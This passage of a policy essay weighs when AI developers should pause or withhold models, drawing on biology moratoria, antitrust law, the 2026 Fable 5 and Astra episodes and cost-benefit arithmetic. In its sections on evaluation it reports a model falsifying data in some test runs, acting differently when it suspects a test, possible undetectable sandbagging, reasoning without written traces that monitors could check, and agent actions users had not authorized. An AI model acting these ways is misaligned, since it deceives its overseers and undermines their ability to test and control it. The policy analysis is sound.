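Others may distrust the officials who would hold the power. The government that gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 could use a pause law to punish a company it disliked. To address this, Amodei proposes limiting the power to specific risks and requiring a defined process with protections against favouritism. That would improve on the June recall, but a regulator also needs enough expert staff to judge a developer's evidence quickly. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need.

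*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. One reason for suspicion is that a company already spending heavily on safety might gain from rules that raise its rivals' costs. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay that also called for shared limits on AI capabilities but named no government body to enforce them (Parekh). Without an enforcer, each company would decide for itself when to withhold a capability.

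Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to act on AI, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Unless he changes his mind, a law to pause AI would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to wait

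If all the leading developers agreed to delay their next models until a flaw was under control, none would fall behind the others, but they would risk violating the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. The Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and an agreement to hold back products limits what customers can buy. Each company may still delay a model on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the autumn.

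Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price when clients were choosing an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that competitors cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. A judge might be more sympathetic to a short delay tied to one flaw, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

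On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The claim looks weak on the public evidence, because similar statements by competitors do not prove an agreement, and the companies later paused at different times and went on releasing models. But the suit still gives executives a reason to avoid discussing delays with one another.

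Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one (Associated Press). In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

One argument against an antitrust exemption is that the companies asking for it could abuse it. A joint delay could save them money on computing while customers paid for older models, and a safety standard could keep out smaller rivals. Companies can also already cooperate a good deal without an exemption. Courts judge joint research and standard-setting by their actual effects on competition, and a company can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. In 2014, federal antitrust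 officials said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems.

The opponents are right that clear guidance should be enough for sharing jailbreaks and test results. But guidance is a poor basis for a joint delay, because it cannot stop private plaintiffs from suing. If Congress wants rivals to wait together, it would do better to let a public body set the delay and the condition for ending it. The companies would then be obeying the law and would not need an agreement among themselves.

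## Whether the biological procedures fit commercial AI agents

Biologists agreed on a joint pause in 1974. AI companies cannot safely do the same, but they or a government might be able to copy other parts of the biologists' procedures. The table compares the three biological pauses with two from the summer of 2026.

| Episode | Who decided | What stopped | How long | What ended it | Was the flaw solved? |
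|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Leading researchers | Two types of gene-splicing experiment | Seven months | Containment rules agreed at Asilomar | No, and nobody yet knew how large the danger was |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2012–13 | The flu researchers | Experiments to make the virus spread between mammals | One year | The researchers' judgment that governments had reviewed containment | No, mitigated |
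| US funding pause, 2014–17 | White House | Federal money for making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | 38 months | A new review procedure | No, mitigated |
| Fable 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department | All customer access | Nearly 19 days | A new classifier and Anthropic's promises | No, mitigated |
| Astra, 2026 | OpenAI | Some training and internal use | Two weeks, or until August 28 for the largest run | New security rules and OpenAI's own tests | No, mitigated |

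Each of these pauses ended when the people in charge accepted a way of managing the danger, before anyone had fixed the flaw. The biologists managed it with grant conditions, secure laboratories and expert panels, which may not work for a product that millions of people use.

### Grants and markets

The US government could stop gain-of-function projects in 2014 because it was paying for them. Customers and investors pay for AI agents, so the government has had to rely on export controls and requests. In June 2026, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, their first such request to an American AI company before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In August, OpenAI told the White House that it planned to delay Astra, though it didn't have to share this (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber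 capabilities*, 2026). Such cooperation is useful, but it is voluntary, unlike the conditions a researcher accepts with a grant.

An AI company that waits can lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, while a virologist who lost funding in 2014 lost time and perhaps a publication. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

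Large customers are the closest thing this market has to a funder. A bank or a government department could refuse to buy an agent until an independent tester had examined it, much as NIH made its guidelines a condition of its grants. This would not protect people who buy their own subscriptions, just as NIH's rules did not cover privately funded laboratories.

Product regulation could cover everyone. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). The comparison is useful, though all brakes fail occasionally. Drivers accept this partly because regulators set a standard for brakes and can order a recall, but no US regulator has set a standard for agents.

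### A few laboratories and a few companies

Clark (2025) writes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that only a handful of laboratories could do the disputed experiments in 1975. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan thinks this made it possible to keep the work more or less under control, according to Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025).

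Few companies can build a frontier model either, so the number of developers is not the main obstacle. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* contrasts the biologists, many of whom were at universities and collaborated with one another, with AI developers, most of whom work for private companies. The biologists did compete, and Berg's caution let Cohen and Boyer get ahead of him, but the delay did not threaten his employer's revenue.

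Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for RAND, that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without a consensus on the risks. Vermeer cites an open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Developers, including many who had signed the letter, ignored it. The failure of the 2023 letter is weaker evidence against a narrow, temporary pause like the one in the Berg letter.

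Biologists have also found it harder to agree as their field has grown. After the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 appeared, scientists called for a moratorium on altering the genes of human embryos, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes. Other researchers had known about the experiment and not stopped it (Vermeer). A shared norm may restrain most scientists, but someone has to be able to enforce it against the rest.

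### Secure laboratories and open inboxes

A P4 laboratory keeps an organism away from the public, but a developer cannot isolate a finished email agent in the same way, because the agent has to read messages from the public to be useful. Isolation is better suited to training and testing, where the break-in at Hugging Face began.

For commercial agents, the weakened bacteria of the 1970s are a better guide. A developer can similarly limit what a hijacked agent could do, for example by leaving out the ability to make payments or blocking email to unknown addresses. But these limits are easier to undo, because a customer can quickly connect an agent to a bank account, while a laboratory worker could not easily repair a weakened bacterium.

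The number of users also changes the kind of risk. Suppose ten laboratories each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting a virus escape. Together they would have about one escape a century. A million agents, each with the same yearly chance of a serious failure, would have about 1,000 failures a year. Most would affect one person or company, while a single escaped virus could start a pandemic.

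A developer can therefore learn from an agent's early failures and improve it, whereas learning about pandemics this way would be unacceptable. A staged release is thus much easier to defend for an email agent than for an enhanced flu virus. The argument is weaker for a model that can attack power grids, because one misuse could be catastrophic. It may also be weaker for agents that work together. Baronchelli's research suggests that testing agents one at a time cannot always predict how a group will behave, so a small failure could spread.

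### Evidence that goes out of date

The results NIH's virologists got from feeding mice bacteria carrying polyoma DNA still hold, but evidence about an AI safeguard goes out of date sooner because attackers look for ways around it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the hacking safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem before launch, but the institute could not verify the final version.

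Asilomar offers little guidance here because its organizers considered deliberate misuse outside the meeting's scope. This was a serious omission even in 1975. According to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025), the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

Unlike the virologists' bacteria, a model may act differently when it appears to be in a test. Apollo Research gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction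 (OpenAI).

Approval of an AI model should therefore expire. NIH could exempt research with E. coli K-12 in 1981 and leave it exempt, but AI developers need to repeat their tests when they change a model or when new attacks appear. OpenAI already does part of this by testing each new model against old jailbreaks.

### Years of deliberation

The US funding pause lasted 38 months. A pause of that length ending in December 2026 would have begun in October 2023, a year before Anthropic gave developers its first agent that could operate a computer. If a panel took that long to review one agent, the product would probably be obsolete by the time the panel reported.

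However, the government spent those 38 months designing a review procedure, not judging an experiment. Once NIH had a procedure for changing its recombinant DNA rules, it revised them about every three months. In June 2026 the Commerce Department and Anthropic reached a settlement in under three weeks, but they had to invent the terms during the dispute. A permanent review body with its own staff and agreed tests could probably keep up with new models if the government set it up before the next emergency.

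### Who tests the model, and who judges the results

During the funding pause, the government hired Gryphon Scientific to analyse the risks and benefits of the research, and the government's biosecurity board discussed them at public meetings. The government was not neutral, because it funded the research, but the virologists whose projects were at stake did not choose the analyst or write the conclusions.

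OpenAI staff wrote a confidential report on Astra's safeguards, and the company's own leaders decided the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published a summary in the system card on the day the release began. Six days later, it expanded the card's discussion of limitations, adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" (OpenAI). Under NIH's 1978 procedure, the public would have seen a proposed change at least 30 days before the committee debated it.

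Outside groups also tested Astra, but they had little time. Apollo had three days, and the UK institute could not finish testing whether Astra could evade monitoring when working as an agent. The institute found that Astra could often solve competition mathematics problems of about 31 minutes' difficulty without writing down any reasoning, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes Astra harder to supervise, because monitors have less written reasoning to check.

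A developer's own tests sometimes show more danger than outside tests do. OpenAI's experts had seen Astra break into hardened software, but Irregular, an outside security laboratory, saw no successful attacks on the fully hardened targets in its tests. OpenAI relied on the more worrying evidence and rated the model Critical. It also disclosed that it probably could not reliably detect Astra secretly underperforming in a test.

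Developers have resources that few outsiders can match. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used computing power equivalent to running a single A100, a type of AI chip, for 200,000 hours, or about 23 years. The automated attackers could also read Astra's private reasoning, which made weaknesses easier to find. Repeating all this work would be wasteful for a public body, which would do more good by choosing some of the tests, checking a sample of the results and publishing its own conclusion.

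CAISI, the UK institute and the evaluators inside Anthropic each provide part of this. CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed, and it belongs to a department that has already forced a recall. The UK institute employs expert attackers and does not profit from a release, though it depends on companies for access. The evaluators inside Anthropic can follow its work over time, while a tester who arrives just before launch sees only the nearly finished model. However, these evaluators can stay only as long as the company permits it.

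None of these evaluators can block a release on its own authority. Transformer argued that their tests are of limited use while companies don't have to act on the results. Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but wanted independent oversight of such decisions. He warned that companies might capture the process for their own benefit.

### What developers can do with a hosted model

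Nobody can recall an escaped virus, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within hours of the government's order. The developer can also patch every customer's version at once, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent after CAISI's report, and keep records of how people use the model.

*OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes another use of this control. OpenAI had let some of its staff use a model designed to work on difficult problems for long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem. But its persistence also gave it more opportunities to do things that users had not authorized, and OpenAI's earlier tests had missed some of these failures. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and later restored limited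 access under monitoring.

This control has limits. The monitor on Astra runs alongside the agent's work, so the agent can do harm before the monitor intervenes. Switching off a model does not recover a file it has already leaked. Some business customers also connect to Astra in a way that prevents the monitor from linking their requests or pausing the task automatically (OpenAI).

### Why open-weight models are different

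Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone can download and run the model. The developers can then no longer recall it, patch every copy or see how people use it. Users can run the model without the safety classifiers on the developer's servers and train it further to weaken its refusals.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI postponed its open-weight model for the second time. Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests and did not know how long they would take (Analytics Insight's *OpenAI pulls brakes on open-weight AI model*). A developer can give an open-weight model to a few testers first, but it cannot recall the weights once it publishes them. It should therefore require stronger evidence of safety before publishing than it would for a hosted model with the same abilities.

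The loss of control matters most for misuse. With prompt injection, whoever runs the agent can still limit its permissions. But attackers can practise on their own copy of the model for as long as they like without anyone seeing their failed attempts.

Open weights also have safety benefits. Outsiders can study the model without asking permission or having to finish within three days. Vermeer cites a 2023 statement published by Mozilla arguing that openness and broad access are needed to reduce harm from AI. Vermeer replies that supporters still have to explain how openness would deal with the most serious risks.

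Governments may struggle to stop dangerous model weights from spreading. Vermeer compares them to encryption software, whose export the United States restricted until the late 1990s. Determined users got strong encryption anyway, while the rules probably cost American companies sales and left behind weak "export-grade" versions that caused security problems for years. The comparison is imperfect because a frontier model costs far more to create than an encryption program, but people can copy either one once it is published.

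When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model V4 in 2026, it estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the leading models (Transformer). If dangerous skills reach open models at the same pace, withholding a hosted model gives defenders only a few months to prepare. That may be enough time to fix the most important software, but not to wait for a perfect safeguard.

### The argument over Asilomar

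In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the conference's 50th anniversary. Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University and one of the organizers, described three competing accounts of the original meeting, as a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of research, or an elite's attempt to avoid regulation (Clark).

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the history of recombinant DNA research to argue that dangerous AI research can proceed under careful controls without sacrificing progress. It points to decades of recombinant DNA work without a documented public health incident. The rules deserve only some of the credit for that record, because the most common laboratory strain turned out to be harmless. The history is better evidence that strict early rules need not cripple a field than that they keep it safe.

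Critics object that the scientists made the rules themselves. Stilgoe points out in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation* that the scientists set the agenda for a meeting about their own work. Senator Ted Kennedy complained in 1975 that they were making public policy and "making it in private".

There is good evidence that the scientists wanted to avoid outside regulation. Alex Capron, who attended, recalls that legal experts warned them that others would regulate them if they did not act (Michigan Public). That motive gives outsiders a reason to check the rules, though it does not make the rules bad. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that this kind of self-regulation can protect scientists' autonomy for a time but has ultimately led to distrust. AI companies have even more reason to accept outside checks, because they sell the products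 they are judging.

Cobb thinks people should debate a technology before it is commercialized, and that it is already too late to do much to restrict AI. The events of 2026 suggest he is too pessimistic. The government forced Fable 5 off the market in a day, and OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch. But these decisions concerned individual models, and Cobb may still be right about the industry as a whole.

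The anniversary meeting was much more inclusive than the original. It brought together participants from six continents and covered subjects from biological weapons to AI in biotechnology. They published 27 statements, each supported by about 30 people or more, but adopted no common rules. They hardly discussed gain-of-function research, although the organizers had raised it. The smaller group in 1975 had reached a decision in three and a half days, and Vermeer thinks its narrow, technical agenda made agreement easier.

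Outsiders can also reach a decision, as the citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did in 1977. Its question was about as specific as whether one AI agent is ready for release, and a panel deciding that could work in much the same way.

### What AI developers and governments could copy

Containment by risk level would suit agents well if the level depended on what the agent can reach and do, with the fewest restrictions on reading public web pages and the most on moving money. From the start, the rules also need a procedure for revising them, which NIH's first guidelines lacked.

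Outside review could work too, but the developer should not decide which releases need it. NIH decided which gain-of-function projects to send to the health department for review, and it sent very few. Reviewers would also need earlier access and more time than Apollo had with Astra.

The easiest procedure to copy would be writing down the conditions for ending a pause. In 2014 the White House asked only for deliberation and a new policy before its research pause could end. An AI developer can set a more useful condition because it can repeat the attack that caused the pause, and new variations of it, on the repaired system within days. It should say beforehand which tests the system must pass and who outside the company will check the results.

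## Criteria for withholding, with worked numbers

A developer has to decide whether to withhold a capability before using a written condition to decide when to release it. Rough arithmetic can help with the first decision. The numbers below are illustrative unless they come from a named source, and one unit could be a million dollars.

### The basic rule

The developer needs four estimates:

- **B** is the monthly benefit of releasing the product, compared with what people would otherwise use.
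- **H** is the monthly harm the flaw would do after release.
- **Tw** is the number of months until a fix if the developer withholds the product.
- **Tr** is the number of months until a fix if the developer releases it.

Withholding costs people B a month for Tw months. Releasing costs them H a month for Tr months. After the fix, both routes lead to the same product. If later gains and losses count as much as earlier ones, withholding is better when:

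B × Tw < H × Tr

If B = 10, H = 4, Tw = 2 and Tr = 12, withholding loses 20 in benefit and releasing causes 48 in harm. Although the product would do more good than harm every month, waiting is better because the fix would come 10 months sooner.

A developer might fix a withheld product sooner because it earns nothing from the product until the repair is done. After a release, the same engineers also have to answer customers and build new features. But use can also speed up a repair by showing how the flaw behaves. If Tw and Tr are equal, they cancel out, and waiting is justified only if H is greater than B. Equal times are a sensible starting assumption, and a developer that expects them to differ should explain why.

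B is easy to overstate. When customers can keep using an older model, as they could after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, B is only the value of the improvement over that model.

To estimate H, a developer can start from an attack rate. About 1,500 successful injections a year against the email agent, which has a million users, is 125 a month. If the agent is worth a dollar a month to each user, B is $1 million a month, and H reaches $1 million only if the average hijacking costs $8,000. At the previous model's attack rate, about $440 would be enough. A developer may not know exactly what a hijacking costs, but it can probably tell whether the figure is above or below $8,000.

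### When no fix is coming

If nobody knows how to solve a flaw, withholding a capability until it is solved means withholding it indefinitely. The developer then has to compare the monthly loss from withholding the capability, B, with the monthly loss from releasing it, H. If B is 10 and H is 4, the developer should release it. If H is 12, the developer should withhold it, but only until it can bring H below 10.

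In such a case, withholding has to end at a set level of mitigation, because requiring a complete solution would keep the product off the market permanently. Suppose three months of work on safeguards would cut H from 12 to 3, whether or not the product is on sale. Over those months, waiting forgoes 30 in benefits and releasing causes 36 in harm, so the developer should wait and then release with the flaw still present.

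### Partial releases

A limited release can often be better than either releasing the full capability or withholding it. Take B = 10 and H = 12 again, and suppose a limited release, such as an email agent that cannot make payments, keeps 70% of the benefit and 20% of the harm.

| Choice | Benefit lost per month | Harm per month | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Limited release | 3 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
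| Full release | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The limited release is the better choice because it removes much more of the harm than of the benefit. Reducing the number of users would not do this by itself. Giving the full product to a random 20% of customers would keep 20% of both, so the loss would be 8 in forgone benefit plus 2.4 in harm, or 10.4, which is slightly worse than withholding. When H is greater than B, a small trial is worth running only if the developer learns something from it or the chosen users are safer than average.

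Limiting what an agent can do becomes more important as agents improve. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* models a company that chooses how much AI to deploy and how much to spend on security. When breaches are costly and oversight is weak, better AI can lead the company to deploy less of it, because more capable systems get access to more. This happens less often when better oversight reduces the damage from a breach.

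### Harm that cannot be undone

Some harm continues after the fix arrives, which the basic rule does not account for. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on whether an effect would fade by itself and whether anyone could undo it. A wave of spam fades, but the leak of a medical record does not fade and cannot be undone, and nobody can recall published model weights.

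Economists studied this problem in the 1970s in the context of wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced what economists now call quasi-option value, the value of learning more before taking an irreversible step. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument with two periods. An owner who builds on the land now is committed in both periods, while one who preserves it can still build later, after finding out what the land is worth.

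The second owner can pick the best action for each outcome, while the first must pick one action for all of them. In Fisher's notation, the option value is the expected value of the maximum minus the maximum of the expected values. It is never negative, and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose publication would bring a benefit of 20 this quarter and 100 afterwards. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the model has a dangerous ability, in which case publication would cause permanent harm of 1,000.

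- **Publish now:** The benefit is 120 and the expected harm is 100, for a net gain of 20.
- **Test for a quarter first:** The developer gives up 20. If the test always detects the ability, there is a 90% chance of publishing safely and gaining 100, which is worth 90.

Publishing now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, since 20 is more than zero. Waiting is still worth 70 more.

This result depends on how many dangerous models the test detects. If it detected only half, waiting would be worth 45. If it detected fewer than about 22%, waiting would be worth less than 20, and the developer should publish at once or find a better test. Fisher points out that an option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn something by waiting. A developer that delays in order to learn should therefore be able to name the test or event it is waiting for.

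An off switch also changes the answer. If the developer hosted the same model on its own servers, it might be able to limit the harm to 100 by shutting the model down. Releasing now would then be worth 20 + 90 − 10 = 100, compared with 90 for testing first, so the early benefit would be worth the risk even though the flaw and its probability are the same as before.

Option value can also distract from simpler questions. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. An AI developer should likewise put most of its effort into estimating H.

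### Flaws that appear only in use

Waiting helps a developer learn only if the flaw can be found without customers using the capability. Economists who study AI adoption disagree about whether it can, so they give different advice.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about a technology's dangers over time, however few of them use it. They conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up as years pass without a disaster. In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average, and half of the sectors using it could not switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years.

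If the technology improves faster, the figure rises to almost 60 years, because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. A short delay also gives up little of a benefit that will keep growing for decades. They warn that the conclusions depend on their assumptions, and nobody should use 40 years as a forecast for AI agents.

The economist Joshua Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his model, people discover harm only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely, so they learn nothing about harm by waiting alone.

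Suppose a product brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but does 40 of damage per period if it turns out to be harmful. The chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of customers who have the product. Without discounting, his model gives these results:

| Chance that the product is harmful | Best first step if use can be reversed | Best first step if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
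| 20% | Release to everyone (worth 10) | Release to two-thirds of customers (worth 4.7) |
| 30% | Release to everyone (worth 5) | Release to nobody (worth 0) |

The 30% row shows the value of learning through use. On average, the product loses 2 in the first period, since the benefit is 10 and the expected damage is 12. But the developer then knows whether to continue, so the second period is worth 7 on average. If customers could not stop using a harmful product, the same release would lose 4 overall.

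The right assumption depends on the flaw. A laboratory can search for new prompt injections, as OpenAI did with its automated attacker, so time spent testing is useful. A laboratory is less likely to reproduce the large, untidy inbox in which Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction. Gans's model fits flaws like that one better, provided that the developer monitors the product closely enough to notice the harm and can switch it off.

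Many products have flaws of both kinds. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning from both use and waiting. They recommend a cap on how far a company can scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. In their model, such a cap gives the best worst-case result even if the regulator does not know what the company has learned or how far its interests differ from the public's. This is partly because a company that learns something worrying can still go more slowly than the cap allows.

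This supports releasing a product in stages with a stated maximum number of users at each stage. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can reduce the scale later, so their argument is stronger for published weights, or for agents that businesses depend on, than for a new chatbot feature that the developer can withdraw overnight.

### Harm to people who did not choose the product

H has to include harm to everyone, but a company bears mainly the harm that drives away its customers. Suppose B is 10, the flaw does 3 of harm to users and 9 to other people, and a fix would take equally long whether or not the product is released. A company that counts only harm to its users would compare 3 with 10 and release the product, but the full harm is 12, so it should wait.

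Acemoglu and Lensman show that this gap makes companies adopt risky technologies too quickly. One remedy in their model is a tax equal to the expected damage that a company would otherwise ignore. They also consider a regulatory sandbox, in which companies may use the technology freely where the possible damage is low but must wait where it is high. Anthropic did something similar within a single product when it released Fable 5 with most biology questions blocked.

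The rule can be unfair even when it counts all the harm. If the flaw does 3 units of harm to users and 5 to outsiders, the total of 8 is less than the benefit of 10, so the rule favours release. But outsiders would bear most of the harm while users get the benefit. Counting outsiders' harm double would raise the total to 13, and the rule would then favour withholding the capability.

The right weight cannot be calculated. Where money can make up for the harm, the developer could compensate outsiders in full, and if it finds this too expensive, it probably should not release the product. Money cannot make up for a death, so a public body should set the limit for harm of that kind.

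### Rivals with the same capability

If attackers and customers can already use a rival's product, a release adds less harm but also less benefit. If the rival already supplies 80% of both, the benefit B falls from 10 to 2 and the harm H from 12 to 2.4, so withholding is still better. Releasing can be better only if attackers can switch to the rival more easily than customers can, which is plausible for jailbreaks.

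Relying on what rivals might do is riskier. Suppose three companies could each release a model that brings 4 units of benefit a month, and attackers would do 20 units of harm with whichever model they could get. The first release adds all the harm, so a company that expects the others to go ahead can call its own release harmless. If all three reason this way, the public gets 12 units of benefit and 20 of harm. A developer should therefore count only products that are already available.

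OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* comes close to this. The company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These are good conditions, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them and may change them in its rewrite of the framework.

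Anthropic has promised to acknowledge in its risk reports when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies. Publishing figures for both the absolute risk and the added risk would let readers see how much of the case for a release depends on rivals.

### A checklist

Before releasing a product with a known flaw, a developer should write down its answers to these questions:

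1. What is the flaw, and whom could it hurt besides the user?
2. What are B, H, Tw and Tr, and how wrong could each estimate be?
3. Can anyone fix the flaw? If not, what level of mitigation would be enough?
4. Which functions or users could the developer leave out to remove most of the harm and keep most of the benefit?
5. Could anyone undo the harm? If not, what will the developer learn by waiting, and from which test?
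6. If the case for release depends on a rival, which product is already available, and how much of the benefit does it supply too?
7. What is the ending condition, who outside the company will check it, and what happens if the product has not met it by a certain date?
8. Who makes the decision, by name, and who can overrule that person?

For an email agent that can make payments, the answers to the last two might be: "We will keep payments off until outside testers, using attacks written after the repair, cause an unauthorized payment in at most 1 of 200 scenarios. The head of security decides, and the board can overrule a decision to release. If the agent has not passed by March 1, we will release it without payments." The developer should use the rule to set the pass mark at the failure rate where the harm from payments falls below their benefit.

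A condition for one flaw in one product is a much smaller commitment than a promise about all future models, and the developer can write it using evidence it already has. Companies still have reason to dislike binding themselves in advance. When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, one of its board members wrote of no longer tying the company "to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

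### Guesswork and bias

Most of these inputs are guesses, but the decision may not depend on their exact values. In the first example, the loss from releasing is 2.4 times the loss from withholding. Any one of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of two without changing the decision, although two such errors in the same direction would reverse it. The case for a limited release tolerates larger errors. With B = 10, it is the best of the three choices for any H between about 4 and 35, so a developer who is very unsure about the harm has good reason to look for a partial release.

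Repairs also run late. If the two-month repair in the first example takes five months, the loss from withholding is 50, slightly more than the loss from releasing. Regular reviews may not catch this because each compares withholding with releasing only over the time remaining, so a repair that is always two months from completion would pass every review. The fallback date in the checklist is meant to prevent that.

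A developer that promises both a safety standard and a date may have to break one of the promises. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works through a much larger version of this problem, in which a regulator limits both the monthly risk of losing control of AI and the delay to its development. In this scenario, safety research has to cut the risk by a factor of about 57. That would take at least 17.2 months with all of a company's computing power, and development can last no more than 30 months.

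If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both limits. Nobody has measured that productivity, and Gan's figures for the scenario come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A developer should therefore say in advance whether it will relax the standard or move the date, as Amodei did for Anthropic's pretraining delay.

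Bias is a more serious problem than honest error because it pushes every estimate toward the same answer. Suppose a developer that wants to release the product in the first example raises B and Tw by a quarter and lowers H and Tr by a quarter. The loss now appears to be 31 from withholding and 27 from releasing, so the answer changes from withholding to releasing, although no single estimate looks unreasonable.

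Naming a decider doesn't solve this if the decider works for the company. At OpenAI, company leaders can reject the safety group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right. Companies are also hard to compare because their safety frameworks define risk levels differently and leave different margins for error, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

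The developer should therefore not be the only one to estimate H. It knows most about B and Tw, but outside testers can estimate how often attacks succeed, and insurers or regulators can estimate what each one costs. Anthropic already has suitable rules for choosing the reviewers of its risk reports, who must not have a financial interest in the company. Publishing all four estimates would also let people check them later against what happened.

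### The cost of delay

Delay can also do more harm the longer it lasts. David Mussington (2026) argues in *The Deferral Trap* that institutions which treat avoiding AI as the safe choice wrongly assume that threats will stay the same. Attackers keep improving their own AI, so an institution that waits falls further behind. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about climate change, where waiting for better information allows more warming.

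The rule can account for this by letting B grow over time. Suppose B starts at 10 and rises by 10% a month because attackers are getting better and the product helps defenders. Withholding it for two months then loses 21, only slightly more than the 20 lost without growth. Withholding it for a year loses 214 instead of 120. Mussington's argument is therefore strong against long or open-ended delays but weak against short ones.

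The harm from a flaw can also grow, because attackers share methods that work. If H starts at 4 and rises by 10% a month too, a year of release causes total harm of about 86 instead of 48. Growth then strengthens the case for withholding in the first example, because the harm grows for twelve months and the lost benefit for only two.

Mussington is mainly concerned with institutions that need AI to defend themselves. A developer can often help them without a general release, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. The harm from waiting then grows more slowly, because many of the people who most need the capability already have it.
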